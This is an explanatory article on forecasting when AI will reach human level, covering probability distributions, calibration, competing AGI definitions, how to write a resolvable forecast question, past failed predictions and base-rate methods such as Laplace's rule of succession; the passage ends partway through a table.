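# Calibrated doubt about when AI will reach human level

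## What calibrated doubt about human-level AI means

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that does cognitive work at least as well as people in nearly all fields. Most writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though they define the term differently. Nobody knows when it will arrive, and forecasts differ by decades. Calibrated doubt means estimating how likely it is to arrive within each span of years, giving reasons, and trying to make those probabilities match how often such predictions come true.

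In late 2026, views on when AGI will arrive differ widely, and some people in the industry think it already has. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day see the company's model GPT-6 Astra as the arrival of AGI, although OpenAI made no formal claim that it was, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and announced that AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied, in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition.

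The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI experts, proven forecasters and the public. Its median expert gives 2050 as the date for AGI, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

Part of this gap comes from differing definitions. Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), while LEAP's definition also limits what the system may cost to run. But a shared definition would not end the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), observes that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at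 the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing.

### A forecast is a spread over years

A single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. A full forecast is a probability distribution that divides 100% among the possible years of arrival, with some share left for "much later" and "never". Adding up the shares from today to a given year gives the cumulative probability, the chance that AI will have reached human level by then. The median is the year in which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. People in the field call the whole distribution a timeline, but they usually quote only the median.

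Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast shows how much a single date leaves out. He co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading figure among those who expect AGI early. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord goes through Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely single year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such a system will exist by then. His median is 2030, and he leaves a 10% chance that it will take until after 2050. Ord splits the same distribution by American presidential terms and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later.

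Crowd forecasts have the same lopsided shape, with a peak fairly soon and a long tail. About 1,900 people on the forecasting platform Metaculus have predicted the date of the first general AI system, and in the second half of 2026 their combined median was November 2030. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of a date between March 2028 and October 2036, a 25% chance of an earlier date, and a 25% chance of a later one.

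Two people can share a median and agree on very little else. Take two invented forecasters, Nora with a narrow timeline and Walter with a wide one:

| Chance that human-level AI exists by the end of | Nora | Walter |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 2% | 20% |
| 2036 | 8% | 34% |
| 2045 | 50% | 50% |
| 2055 | 94% | 60% |
| 2100 | over 99% | 80% |

Walter and Nora both give 2045 as the date for human-level AI, but Walter's probability that it will arrive in the next five years is ten times Nora's. They would give quite different advice to a ministry drawing up a five-year plan. Nora is also much surer that human-level AI will arrive at all. Walter gives a 20% chance that it will arrive after 2100 or never, which Nora almost rules out.

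LEAP's median date for AGI, 2050, applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The total chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%, so the year in which it passes 50% must be somewhat later.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A forecaster is calibrated if her probabilities match how often things happen. For example, about a fifth of the events to which she gives a 20% chance occur. It takes many forecasts to judge calibration, because a 20% forecast could be right whether or not the event happens.

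A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated and tell people nothing. Suppose he answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question. If half the answers turn out to be yes, he is perfectly calibrated. He can even arrange this in advance by tossing a coin each time to decide whether to word the question as "will it happen?" or "will it fail to happen?".

Two forecasters can be equally well calibrated even if one is more accurate. Accuracy is often measured with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. On 100 questions, half of which come out yes, the man who always says 50% scores 0.25 on average. If a woman says 90% on fifty of those questions and 10% on the other fifty, and 45 of the first fifty events and 5 of the second happen, she is exactly as well calibrated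 as he is, but her average score is 0.09.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out in 1973 where such differences come from, and Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, extended his result to forecasts of every type. In the yes-or-no case it reads:

average Brier score = uncertainty − information content + miscalibration

Uncertainty depends only on the events, and here it is 0.25 for both people. Miscalibration is zero for both. Information content measures how well a forecaster tells apart the events that will happen from those that will not. (Pohle calls this "resolution", which has nothing to do with resolving a question.) The man's information content is zero. The woman's is the squared distance between her forecasts and the overall rate of 50%, or 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so her score is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. Pohle criticizes several popular ways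 of checking forecasts because they test for some form of calibration but don't measure information content.

For distributions over dates, statisticians have a related rule, which *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) quotes as "Maximize sharpness subject to calibration". A distribution is sharper the more tightly it bunches around a few values. Nora's timeline is far sharper than Walter's. If the two were forecasting rainfall, a year of records would show whether her confidence was justified. Under this rule, a narrow spread is a merit only if the forecaster is well calibrated. When nobody can check the forecaster's calibration, a narrow spread is a bold claim that has to be supported by argument.

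### Two kinds of doubt

People who call themselves doubtful about human-level AI may hold either of two views, which are shown separately in the table. Nora doubts that it will arrive soon, so she gives the next ten years a low probability. Walter is unsure of the date and spreads his probability so widely that he considers both 2030 and 2090 realistic. Someone can hold both views, for example by giving 5% to the next decade and having no firm opinion about the rest of the century. But the two views need different support, and much confusion comes from defending one with arguments for the other.

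"Nobody knows when it will come" is a good argument for Walter's kind of doubt, and Ord bases his case for broad timelines on it. He argues that well-informed people have disagreed for years, so anyone who settles on a narrow range must think it very unlikely that an equally capable person who disagrees sees the matter more clearly. He adds that many of the experts, including Kokotajlo, hold wide distributions themselves.

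The evidence on expert opinion supports the same conclusion. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares forecasts from five groups, including company leaders, published researchers and skilled general forecasters. It concludes that none of the groups' forecasts seems especially reliable, and that expert opinion can neither confirm nor rule out that AGI will arrive soon.

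Ord's argument that disagreement calls for a wide spread of dates holds only to the extent that the people who disagree deserve similar trust. Company leaders have a financial interest in early dates, and most skilled general forecasters know little about the technology, as 80,000 Hours notes. Someone with solid grounds for discounting one camp could reasonably hold a narrower view than Ord recommends, but such grounds are hard to find because no one has a track record of predicting this event.

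The fact that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive does not by itself make early arrival improbable. Someone who gives a 3% chance of arrival by the end of 2036 is 97% sure that ten more years will pass without it. A person who really had no idea would be foolish to offer those odds, which are about 32 to 1. Admitting ignorance widens a forecast, and whether that raises or lowers the near-term chance depends on where the forecast started. Someone who was certain of 2028 should now give the next few years a lower probability, while someone who was certain of 2060 should give them a higher one. Ord's median date for AI with transformative effects on the world is 2038, but he still gives it about a one in five chance of arriving in the next five years. He told Wiblin in a 2026 interview that he could not rule out arrival within nine months, though he thinks it less likely.

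A fair objection is that nobody knows when engineers will build a space elevator either, yet almost everyone would sensibly give it less than a 20% chance in the next five years. But people base that low estimate on evidence rather than ignorance. They know that no one can yet make a long enough cable of the required strength, or that people have pursued the idea for many decades without success.

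Having no idea when AI will reach human level is compatible with very different probabilities for the next ten years. Someone who spreads the probability evenly over the next thousand years gives the first ten years 1%. Someone who gives equal shares to each tenfold stretch (1 to 10 years from now, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000) gives them 33%. Both are reasonable ways to express ignorance, yet they differ by a factor of more than thirty on the question most people care about. Doubters and enthusiasts alike therefore have to argue for the figure they prefer.

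A wide spread also doesn't excuse anyone from taking the early years seriously. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the published summary of the same interview, lists common errors, including treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. In his essay for Forethought, Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't erupt because the experts also find that outcome credible.

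Doubt about when AI will reach human level can be reasonable whether it is a low probability or one spread over a wide range of dates. Such doubt is informed when it comes with reasons and a list of observations that would change it. Dismissal is refusing the question, or treating the probability as zero, without reasons that any evidence could overturn. The size of the probability does not distinguish informed doubt from dismissal, since an estimate of 3% may rest on careful work and one of 50% may be given with little thought.

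### An event that happens only once

A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day can be checked against the weather 365 times a year. Human-level AI would arrive only once, and by any widely accepted definition it has not arrived yet. No forecast of its arrival has come true, so nobody has a record of accuracy on the question. Sarma and colleagues call this the calibration problem and add that records on other questions may not make up for it. A person may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass a certain exam mark by next year and badly calibrated on when machines will match people in general. AI researchers know the technology but have little practice in forecasting, while practised forecasters know little about the technology. Sarma and colleagues write that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

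Knowing whether human-level AI arrived by the end of 2031 would not settle which forecast was best. Its arrival by then would favour Walter over Nora by ten to one, since he gave it 20% and she gave it 2%, but it would not show that 20% was a better forecast than 60%. If it did not arrive, that would favour Nora by only about 1.2 to 1, since she gave that outcome 98% and Walter gave it 80%. Years without human-level AI therefore do little to show which of two such forecasts is better, though they count strongly against anyone who was nearly certain of an early date.

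We therefore have to judge a forecast by how the forecaster made it. For example, a forecaster might be asked whether an AI system that meets LEAP's definition of AGI will exist by the end of 2036. She first words the question so that a referee could later answer yes or no, and takes a starting probability from base rates, meaning how often comparable things have happened. Then she looks at how well different forecasters have done on questions that have since been answered, and decides how far to trust the surveys, the crowds and the models of AI progress. Next she considers the technical reasons for doubt, and checks honestly that none of them is just an excuse to dismiss the possibility. Finally, she writes down what would change her mind, and revises her forecast if it happens.

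## Choosing a question that can be settled

"When will AI reach human level?" is too vague to forecast. Two people could watch the same system do the same work in 2036 and still disagree about whether it had reached human level. A forecaster therefore starts by writing resolution criteria, the conditions used to judge whether a forecast came true. These specify what the system must be able to do, how well it must do it, by what date, and who will judge.

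### The prediction "AGI 2027"

Every autumn the investor Nathan Benaich publishes the State of AI Report, which reviews the field and ends with predictions for the next twelve months. He and his colleagues grade those predictions a year later. The last of the nine predictions in the report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027."

The other eight predictions describe events. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases made by AI agents. In a year, anyone can look up whether such a rule exists. Under the grading rules of the State of AI Report (2026), every prediction should have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". "AGI 2027" has no threshold, because Benaich does not define AGI. Its deadline is also unclear, since the year ends in December but the next report is due in the autumn. The commentator Jason Lee (2026)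 points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?") that other groups of forecasters write down their definition first.

The graders could still pick a definition in 2027, but by then they would know what AI can do and which definition would make the prediction come true. Even one vague word can make a prediction hard to grade. In 2025, Benaich's team predicted that AI agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery from start to finish. Several groups then reported discoveries, but there was no broad agreement on how significant they were, and the team graded the prediction as partly right.

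An earlier essay, *Situational Awareness*, forecast AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) treats that forecast more carefully, grading the essay's main predictions and stating in advance what evidence would change each verdict. The verdicts were that three predictions were on track, one was clearly wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade.

### Six definitions in use

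OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* quotes it. Sarma and colleagues note that this doesn't specify which tasks count or what "most" means. For example, a system could do more than half of all tasks, but only the worst-paid ones.

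Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), but the term has had two meanings. In an older survey, it meant AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In the recent large surveys, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), it means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much higher bar, and the wording matters a great deal, since the same researchers gave far later dates when asked about the full automation of labour.

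Kokotajlo's forecast uses a standard called top-expert-dominating AI. To meet it, an AI must match the best professionals at cognitive tasks that include learning new skills and adapting to unfamiliar situations.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult rather than with professionals. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, adapts the tests psychologists use for them, and gives each ability a tenth of the total score. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

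Those scores are now well out of date, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no others on the project's website. Their definition has detailed tests, but nobody is appointed to grade systems on them, so anyone may do it, and readers decide whether the grades seem reasonable.

Metaculus uses four tests. Its question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), is about a single system that can do all of the following:

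- pass a two-hour conversation test in which human judges try hard to unmask it;
- assemble a complicated model car, given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions;
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, with no subject below 75%;
- solve at least 90% of the programming problems in a set called APPS at the first attempt.

Metaculus also makes its administrators the judges of whether the conversation test was well designed. 80,000 Hours criticizes the definition as both too strict and too lax. The robotics test could delay a positive answer until long after AI can do most remote work. But a system could pass all four tests without being able to do most remote jobs, because none of the tests measures the ability to carry out long projects or have original scientific insights.

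The LEAP panel's definition has two criteria. First, a commercially available system must do better than a 90th-percentile professional did in 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Second, running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

| Definition | Human standard | Range of work | Cost limit |
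|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "humans" | most economically valuable work | none |
| HLMI in recent surveys | human workers | every task | cheaper than people |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | the best professionals | virtually all cognitive tasks | none |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | a well-educated adult | ten cognitive abilities | none |
| Metaculus | set marks, and passing as human | four tests, one of them physical | none |
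| LEAP | the 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in every such job | five times human cost |

These definitions cannot all be ranked by how hard they are to meet. A system could match the best experts in every field but fail LEAP's test because it costs fifty times as much as they do. Forecasts made under different definitions therefore estimate the dates of different events, and averaging them doesn't give a meaningful estimate for any one event.

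### Three stages that forecasters mix up

People who share a definition may still be forecasting different moments. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. In the first, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when people use that capability in common products and everyday work. The third begins when AI measurably changes productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries.

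Suppose a company builds a human-level system in 2029, customers start using it in 2031, and the effect on employment becomes large only in 2045. An AI researcher who predicted "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicted "no major labour effect until 2045" would both be right. Sarma and colleagues give this pair of forecasts as an example and note that computer scientists usually forecast when the system will be built, while economists forecast when it will affect the economy. The gap can be long, as it was when American factories adopted electricity, although software spreads much faster than factory equipment.

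Which stage matters depends on the decision. A ministry planning unemployment insurance can watch the labour market, but an agency worried about dangerous capabilities may need to act before a system goes on sale. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2024 policy exercises, participants' recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### Uneven abilities and the missing threshold

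Some critics think clearer wording won't fully solve the problem, because AI is very good at some things and poor at others, so there may be no single point at which it becomes "human-level". Aguilera Briones argues that the leading definitions measure different quantities and rest on different views of which achievements count, so more evidence about what AI can do will not by itself end the dispute.

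Some statistical evidence points the same way. If models that do well on one test also do well on the others, a single scale of general ability can describe most of the differences between them. Krakauer (2026) looked for such a scale in test scores in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), one scale accounted for 92% of the variation among models on a set of four tests in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after models that reason at length before answering arrived. Only 22 models had scores on all four tests, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

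The way a definition combines uneven abilities can also change the result. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, so strength in mathematics can make up for weakness in memory. If they had multiplied the scores instead, as a geometric mean does, GPT-5's zero for memory would have made its overall score zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) averages the results of a range of rules for combining scores, from lenient to strict. This gives GPT-5 about 24%, compared with the paper's figure of 58% for the simple average.

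Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a total score can mislead. They write that a system could score 90% and still be severely limited because it could not form long-term memories, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. But they reject the conclusion that intelligence is too uneven to study systematically. They think workarounds contribute to that impression. For example, developers give a model huge amounts of text to read at once because it cannot remember last week's work. Testing each ability separately would show which ones the model lacks.

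A threshold also does not require a single scale. A driving test covers steering, parking and road signs, and a learner who is superb at parking still fails if she ignores red lights. LEAP's definition similarly requires a system to reach the standard in every non-physical occupation, so whether it has done so by a given date is a yes-or-no question, however uneven its abilities are.

This reply shows that forecasters can set a threshold, but not that the biggest changes will happen when AI reaches it. By the time AI passes in its weakest occupation, it will probably have been far better than people in many others for years. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) expects today's weaknesses to disappear as models and the tools around them improve. If he is right, AI may reach the different thresholds at around the same time, but if one or two weaknesses persist, it may reach them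 decades apart. A forecaster who expects such a gap should give dates for several thresholds, because a date for the last one would provide little information about the changes before it.

### The argument that AGI is already here

Whether AGI has already arrived also depends on the definition. The research and consulting firm Forrester argues that it has in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. In August 2025, its analysts defined AGI as software that can pursue goals on its own across different fields by learning new skills and working with people and machines. They now say AI meets that definition, although they describe the result as "just barely competent" and well short of superintelligence.

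For Forrester, "general" mainly means broad and independent, and a modest level of skill is enough. Matuschak, a researcher who writes about tools for thinking, made a similar argument about GPT-4. He called it a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it did at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task. LEAP's standard, by contrast, is a highly skilled professional across a whole job.

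Forrester's analysts complain that critics keep raising the standard. They point to Gary Marcus, who helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but then, they say, switched to a list of ten requirements, several of which look more like superintelligence. The complaint is fair when someone changes the test after seeing the result. Forrester avoided that by publishing its criteria in advance, but that does not make them the right criteria for someone who wants to know when AI will match skilled professionals.

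Aguilera Briones tested the stronger claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He applied five kinds of definition to evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under three others, including those based on psychological tests and on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The answer was unclear under economic definitions because he had no evidence that AI was replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions by himself, and AI has improved considerably since, so his results are a better guide to the disagreement than to the abilities of AI in late 2026.

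Someone can therefore accept that AGI exists in Forrester's sense and still give a low probability to AGI in LEAP's sense by 2036.

### Writing the question for 2036

The running question is:

> Will an AI system that meets LEAP's definition of AGI exist by the end of 2036?

The running question takes most of its wording from LEAP's two main criteria, but there are two complications. First, a footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the survey describes the AGI question differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". That wording has a higher human standard, a vaguer range of tasks and no cost limit. The running question uses the main criteria instead of the footnote's wording.

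The second complication is that panellists forecast the year in which more than half of LEAP's panel will agree that AGI exists. If a system meets the definition in 2035 but takes two years to convince most of the panel, LEAP's answer is 2037, while the answer to the running question is yes. The panel could also agree too early, if an impressive system convinced most of its members before anyone had tested it properly. A delay seems more likely, because testing a system across so many occupations takes time.

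The running question therefore needs judges who can decide it after the deadline. Suppose the forecaster appoints five people with experience in testing AI, measuring professional work or judging forecasts, and with no financial interest in the answer. They have until the end of 2037 to decide, by majority, whether a qualifying system was available by 31 December 2036. They may use evidence from 2037, but improvements made to the system in 2037 do not count.

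The best evidence would be blind comparisons, in which experts judge work without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it. The human work should date from 2025 or match the standard of a 90th-percentile professional that year. A developer's announcement is not enough on its own.

No one can test every occupation, so the judges need a sample. If a system falls short in one occupation in twenty, a random sample of 59 will include at least one of those occupations about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). The judges also have to allow for luck within each occupation. If a system can do exactly 90% of an occupation's tasks, it will still get fewer than 45 right in a random sample of 50 more than a third of the time. The judges should fail it only when its score is too low to blame on bad luck.

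If a task takes a professional eight hours at $60 an hour, it costs $480. The cost limit is five times that, so the system may cost up to $2,400 to run, including any failed attempts. The cost of training it does not count.

The forecaster should also rule on awkward cases now, before anyone knows which answer a ruling would favour:

| Case | Ruling |
|---|---|
| A company uses the system internally but does not sell it | Does not count: LEAP's definition requires a commercially available system |
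| The company sells it only to approved customers | Counts |
| Several models work together as one product | Counts, provided no person does part of the work |
| The law reserves a job for people | The judges assess the quality of the work, not whether the system may legally do it |
| It outperforms professionals in every sampled job except one | Does not count |
| It costs seven times as much as human labour in December 2036, and four times in March 2037 | Does not count |
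| It goes on sale in 2034 and is withdrawn in 2035 | Counts, because it existed before the deadline |
| Nobody has run the full set of tests | The judges choose the answer that the public evidence makes more likely |

Some of these rulings could reasonably go the other way. For example, if missing tests meant an automatic "no", the forecast would depend partly on whether anyone paid for the tests. A forecaster can see how much a ruling matters by giving a probability for each version of the question. Her probability without the cost limit must be at least as high as with it, because removing a condition can't make a "yes" less likely. A large gap between the two means that much of her doubt is about price.

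## Starting from base rates and past predictions

Once the question is fixed, the forecaster should choose a starting probability before looking at what today's AI systems can do. Otherwise she can't tell how much of her final answer comes from those systems and how much from what she already believed. The usual starting point is a base rate. For example, a doctor who knows only a patient's age starts from how common a disease is at that age.

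No such table exists for human-level AI, but two long records are relevant. People have been predicting it since the 1950s and trying to build it since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. The record of attempts is more useful, though the predictions are better known.

### The famous failures

Doubters often quote Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so it is unclear whether he meant human-level AI.

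In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. He meant a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity.

In November 1970, Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation made up. The article's accuracy is also doubtful, since it gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. A safer example is Minsky's 1967 book, in which he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

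In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power and expected "computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010". That wording comes from The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue that also repeats the Life quotation without mentioning Minsky's denial.

These men were not typical of their field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The last group was right by most definitions of human-level AI. Not every generation promised human-level AI, though people sometimes say so. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, and that the AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs.

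### A study of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a collection of 257 AI predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance.

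The predicted dates clustered about twenty years ahead. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. Experts often disagreed with each other by fifty years. The fifteen predictions that had already failed clustered in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI, and that recent predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones. They also tested a popular joke that AI researchers expect AI just in time to save them from dying. The data didn't support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

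The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. The comparison had apparently relied on a misreading of a column about how each forecaster had reached the date, in which 62 entries were labeled "expert authority". Good, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had ended up in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction but stood by the broader conclusion, because experts still contradicted each other, many of their predictions had failed, and psychologists' research suggested that expertise in such a task is very hard to develop.

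After the correction, Armstrong sorted the predictions again and found that 54% of those by researchers working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The research group AI Impacts removed duplicates and doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median date of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers in predictions made since 2000. The size of the gap is uncertain because one group has only 13 people and the other 16. The gap also doesn't show that either group knows more, since people who think AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it.

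A bigger weakness is whose predictions the collection includes. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts found that surveys tended to give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. So the cluster at twenty years may partly reflect who chooses to make public predictions.

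### What past failures prove

The failed predictions all failed because human-level AI had not arrived, so each one shouldn't count as separate evidence that it is far away. If fifty more people had repeated Simon's forecast in 1965, human-level AI would be no further off today. It could still be close despite these failures, since even on the day before an invention appears, every prediction that it would already exist has failed.

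The similarity between failed predictions and the rest is weaker evidence than Armstrong and Sotala thought. A prediction made in 1995 could have failed by 2012 only if it expected AI in less than 17 years, so failed predictions overrepresent short timelines. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that if the failed predictions still resemble the whole set, the older predictions probably differed from the newer ones.

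The failures count against the people and methods behind them. Moravec's forecast is evidence that extrapolating computer speed is not enough to predict when AI will reach human level, and Simon's and Minsky's show that founders of a field can badly underestimate its problems. Because of this record, a forecaster should put less trust in confident early dates from insiders, but it doesn't follow that she should be confident of a late date.

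### "Always twenty years away"

Forecasters can keep pushing back their date for human-level AI without being irrational. People also commonly argue that because human-level AI has been twenty years away for decades, the forecasters can't be learning anything, but this is only sometimes true.

Suppose that the chance of AI arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived before, is always the same. If this chance, called the hazard rate, is *h*, the chance of still having no AI after 20 years is (1 − *h*)²⁰. For a median of 20 years, that must equal one half, which makes *h* just under 3.5%. If 20 years then pass without AI, the hazard rate is unchanged, so the median is again 20 years away. Similarly, if a radioactive atom with a half-life of 20 years has survived for a century, the median time until it decays is still 20 years.

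In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, and in 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1970 he moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. He was right to move it, since eleven years had passed without success, but his range, which ended in 2004, was too narrow.

A predicted date that keeps moving back is harder to defend when it comes from a plan. Someone who says that four problems remain and each will take five years should expect to have solved some of them after two decades. If they have solved none and still say "twenty years", they are ignoring their own evidence.

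Keeping the same hazard rate forever would also be a mistake. Someone who had used a rate of just under 3.5% since 1956 would have given only a 9% chance of 70 years without success. After an outcome that unlikely, she should suspect that the true rate is lower, and she needs a rule for how much to lower her estimate.

### The rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out such a rule to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. His answer works as if we had already seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the real trials began.

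For AI, let each year of research be a trial. Instead of two imaginary trials, allow *k* of them, with exactly one success. The steps are then:

1. Before research begins, the chance of success in the first year is 1/*k*.
2. After *n* years of failure there have been *k* + *n* trials, real and imaginary, and still only one success. The chance of success next year is 1/(*k* + *n*).
3. The chance that next year fails is therefore (*k* + *n* − 1)/(*k* + *n*). If it does, the chance that the year after fails too is (*k* + *n*)/(*k* + *n* + 1), and so on.
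4. To get the chance that all of the next *m* years fail, multiply these fractions together. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves

(*k* + *n* − 1)/(*k* + *n* + *m* − 1).

The 70 years from 1956 to 2026 passed without AGI, and ten more remain until the end of 2036. With Laplace's own value, *k* = 2, the chance that the next ten also pass without it is 71/81, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 12%. With *k* = 300, the chance of no AGI is 369/379, so the chance of AGI is 2.6%.

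The formula also makes the point about receding dates more precise. With *k* = 21, the median wait was 20 years in 1956, and would have grown to 40 more years by 1976 and 90 more by 2026. If the only news is failure, the expected wait should get longer. A person who has honestly kept a median of 20 years must also have had encouraging news, and she should be able to say what it was. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates in recent years.

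### Choosing the first-year chance

Even without hindsight, Laplace's value of *k* is far too optimistic for an ambitious research project. It implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, keeps the rule but chooses the first-year chance by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. His definition of AGI is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He uses four comparisons:

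| Comparison | What it suggests for the first-year chance |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1 in 3,000; cautious estimate 1 in 300, optimistic estimate 1 in 50 |
| Technologies that transform work and society | below 1 in 130 |
| Other transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020 | below 1 in 100 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 |

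Davidson finds the first comparison the most informative. He lists 11 past successes of this kind, which took a median of 75 years, but he makes his estimate more cautious because the list leaves out fields that failed. The third comparison is a check on whether the first-year chances are too high. They would be if the same reasoning about ten different technologies implied that several would arrive within a decade.

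He considers all four arguments fairly weak. He uses them to set a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300. That central value implies a 25% chance of AGI within the first century of research and a median wait of about 300 years.

### What counts as a trial

Far more people work on AI in 2026 than in 1960, so a year of research now should count for more. Davidson therefore tries two alternatives to the calendar year as a unit. One is a 1% increase in the total research done so far, measured in years of researchers' work. The other is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system.

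Counting trials by research effort or computing power instead of calendar years raises the estimate, because both have grown quickly and Davidson expected them to keep growing. For research effort, he assumed that a typical field grows by 4.3% a year and AI research by about 11%, so each calendar year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The 70 years since 1956 then count as about 174 ordinary years, and the next ten as about 25. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 rises from 2.6% to 5%.

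The same arithmetic shows how much the other choices matter for the running question:

| First-year chance | Years since 1956 | Years since 2000 | Research effort since 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 12% | 27% | 12% |
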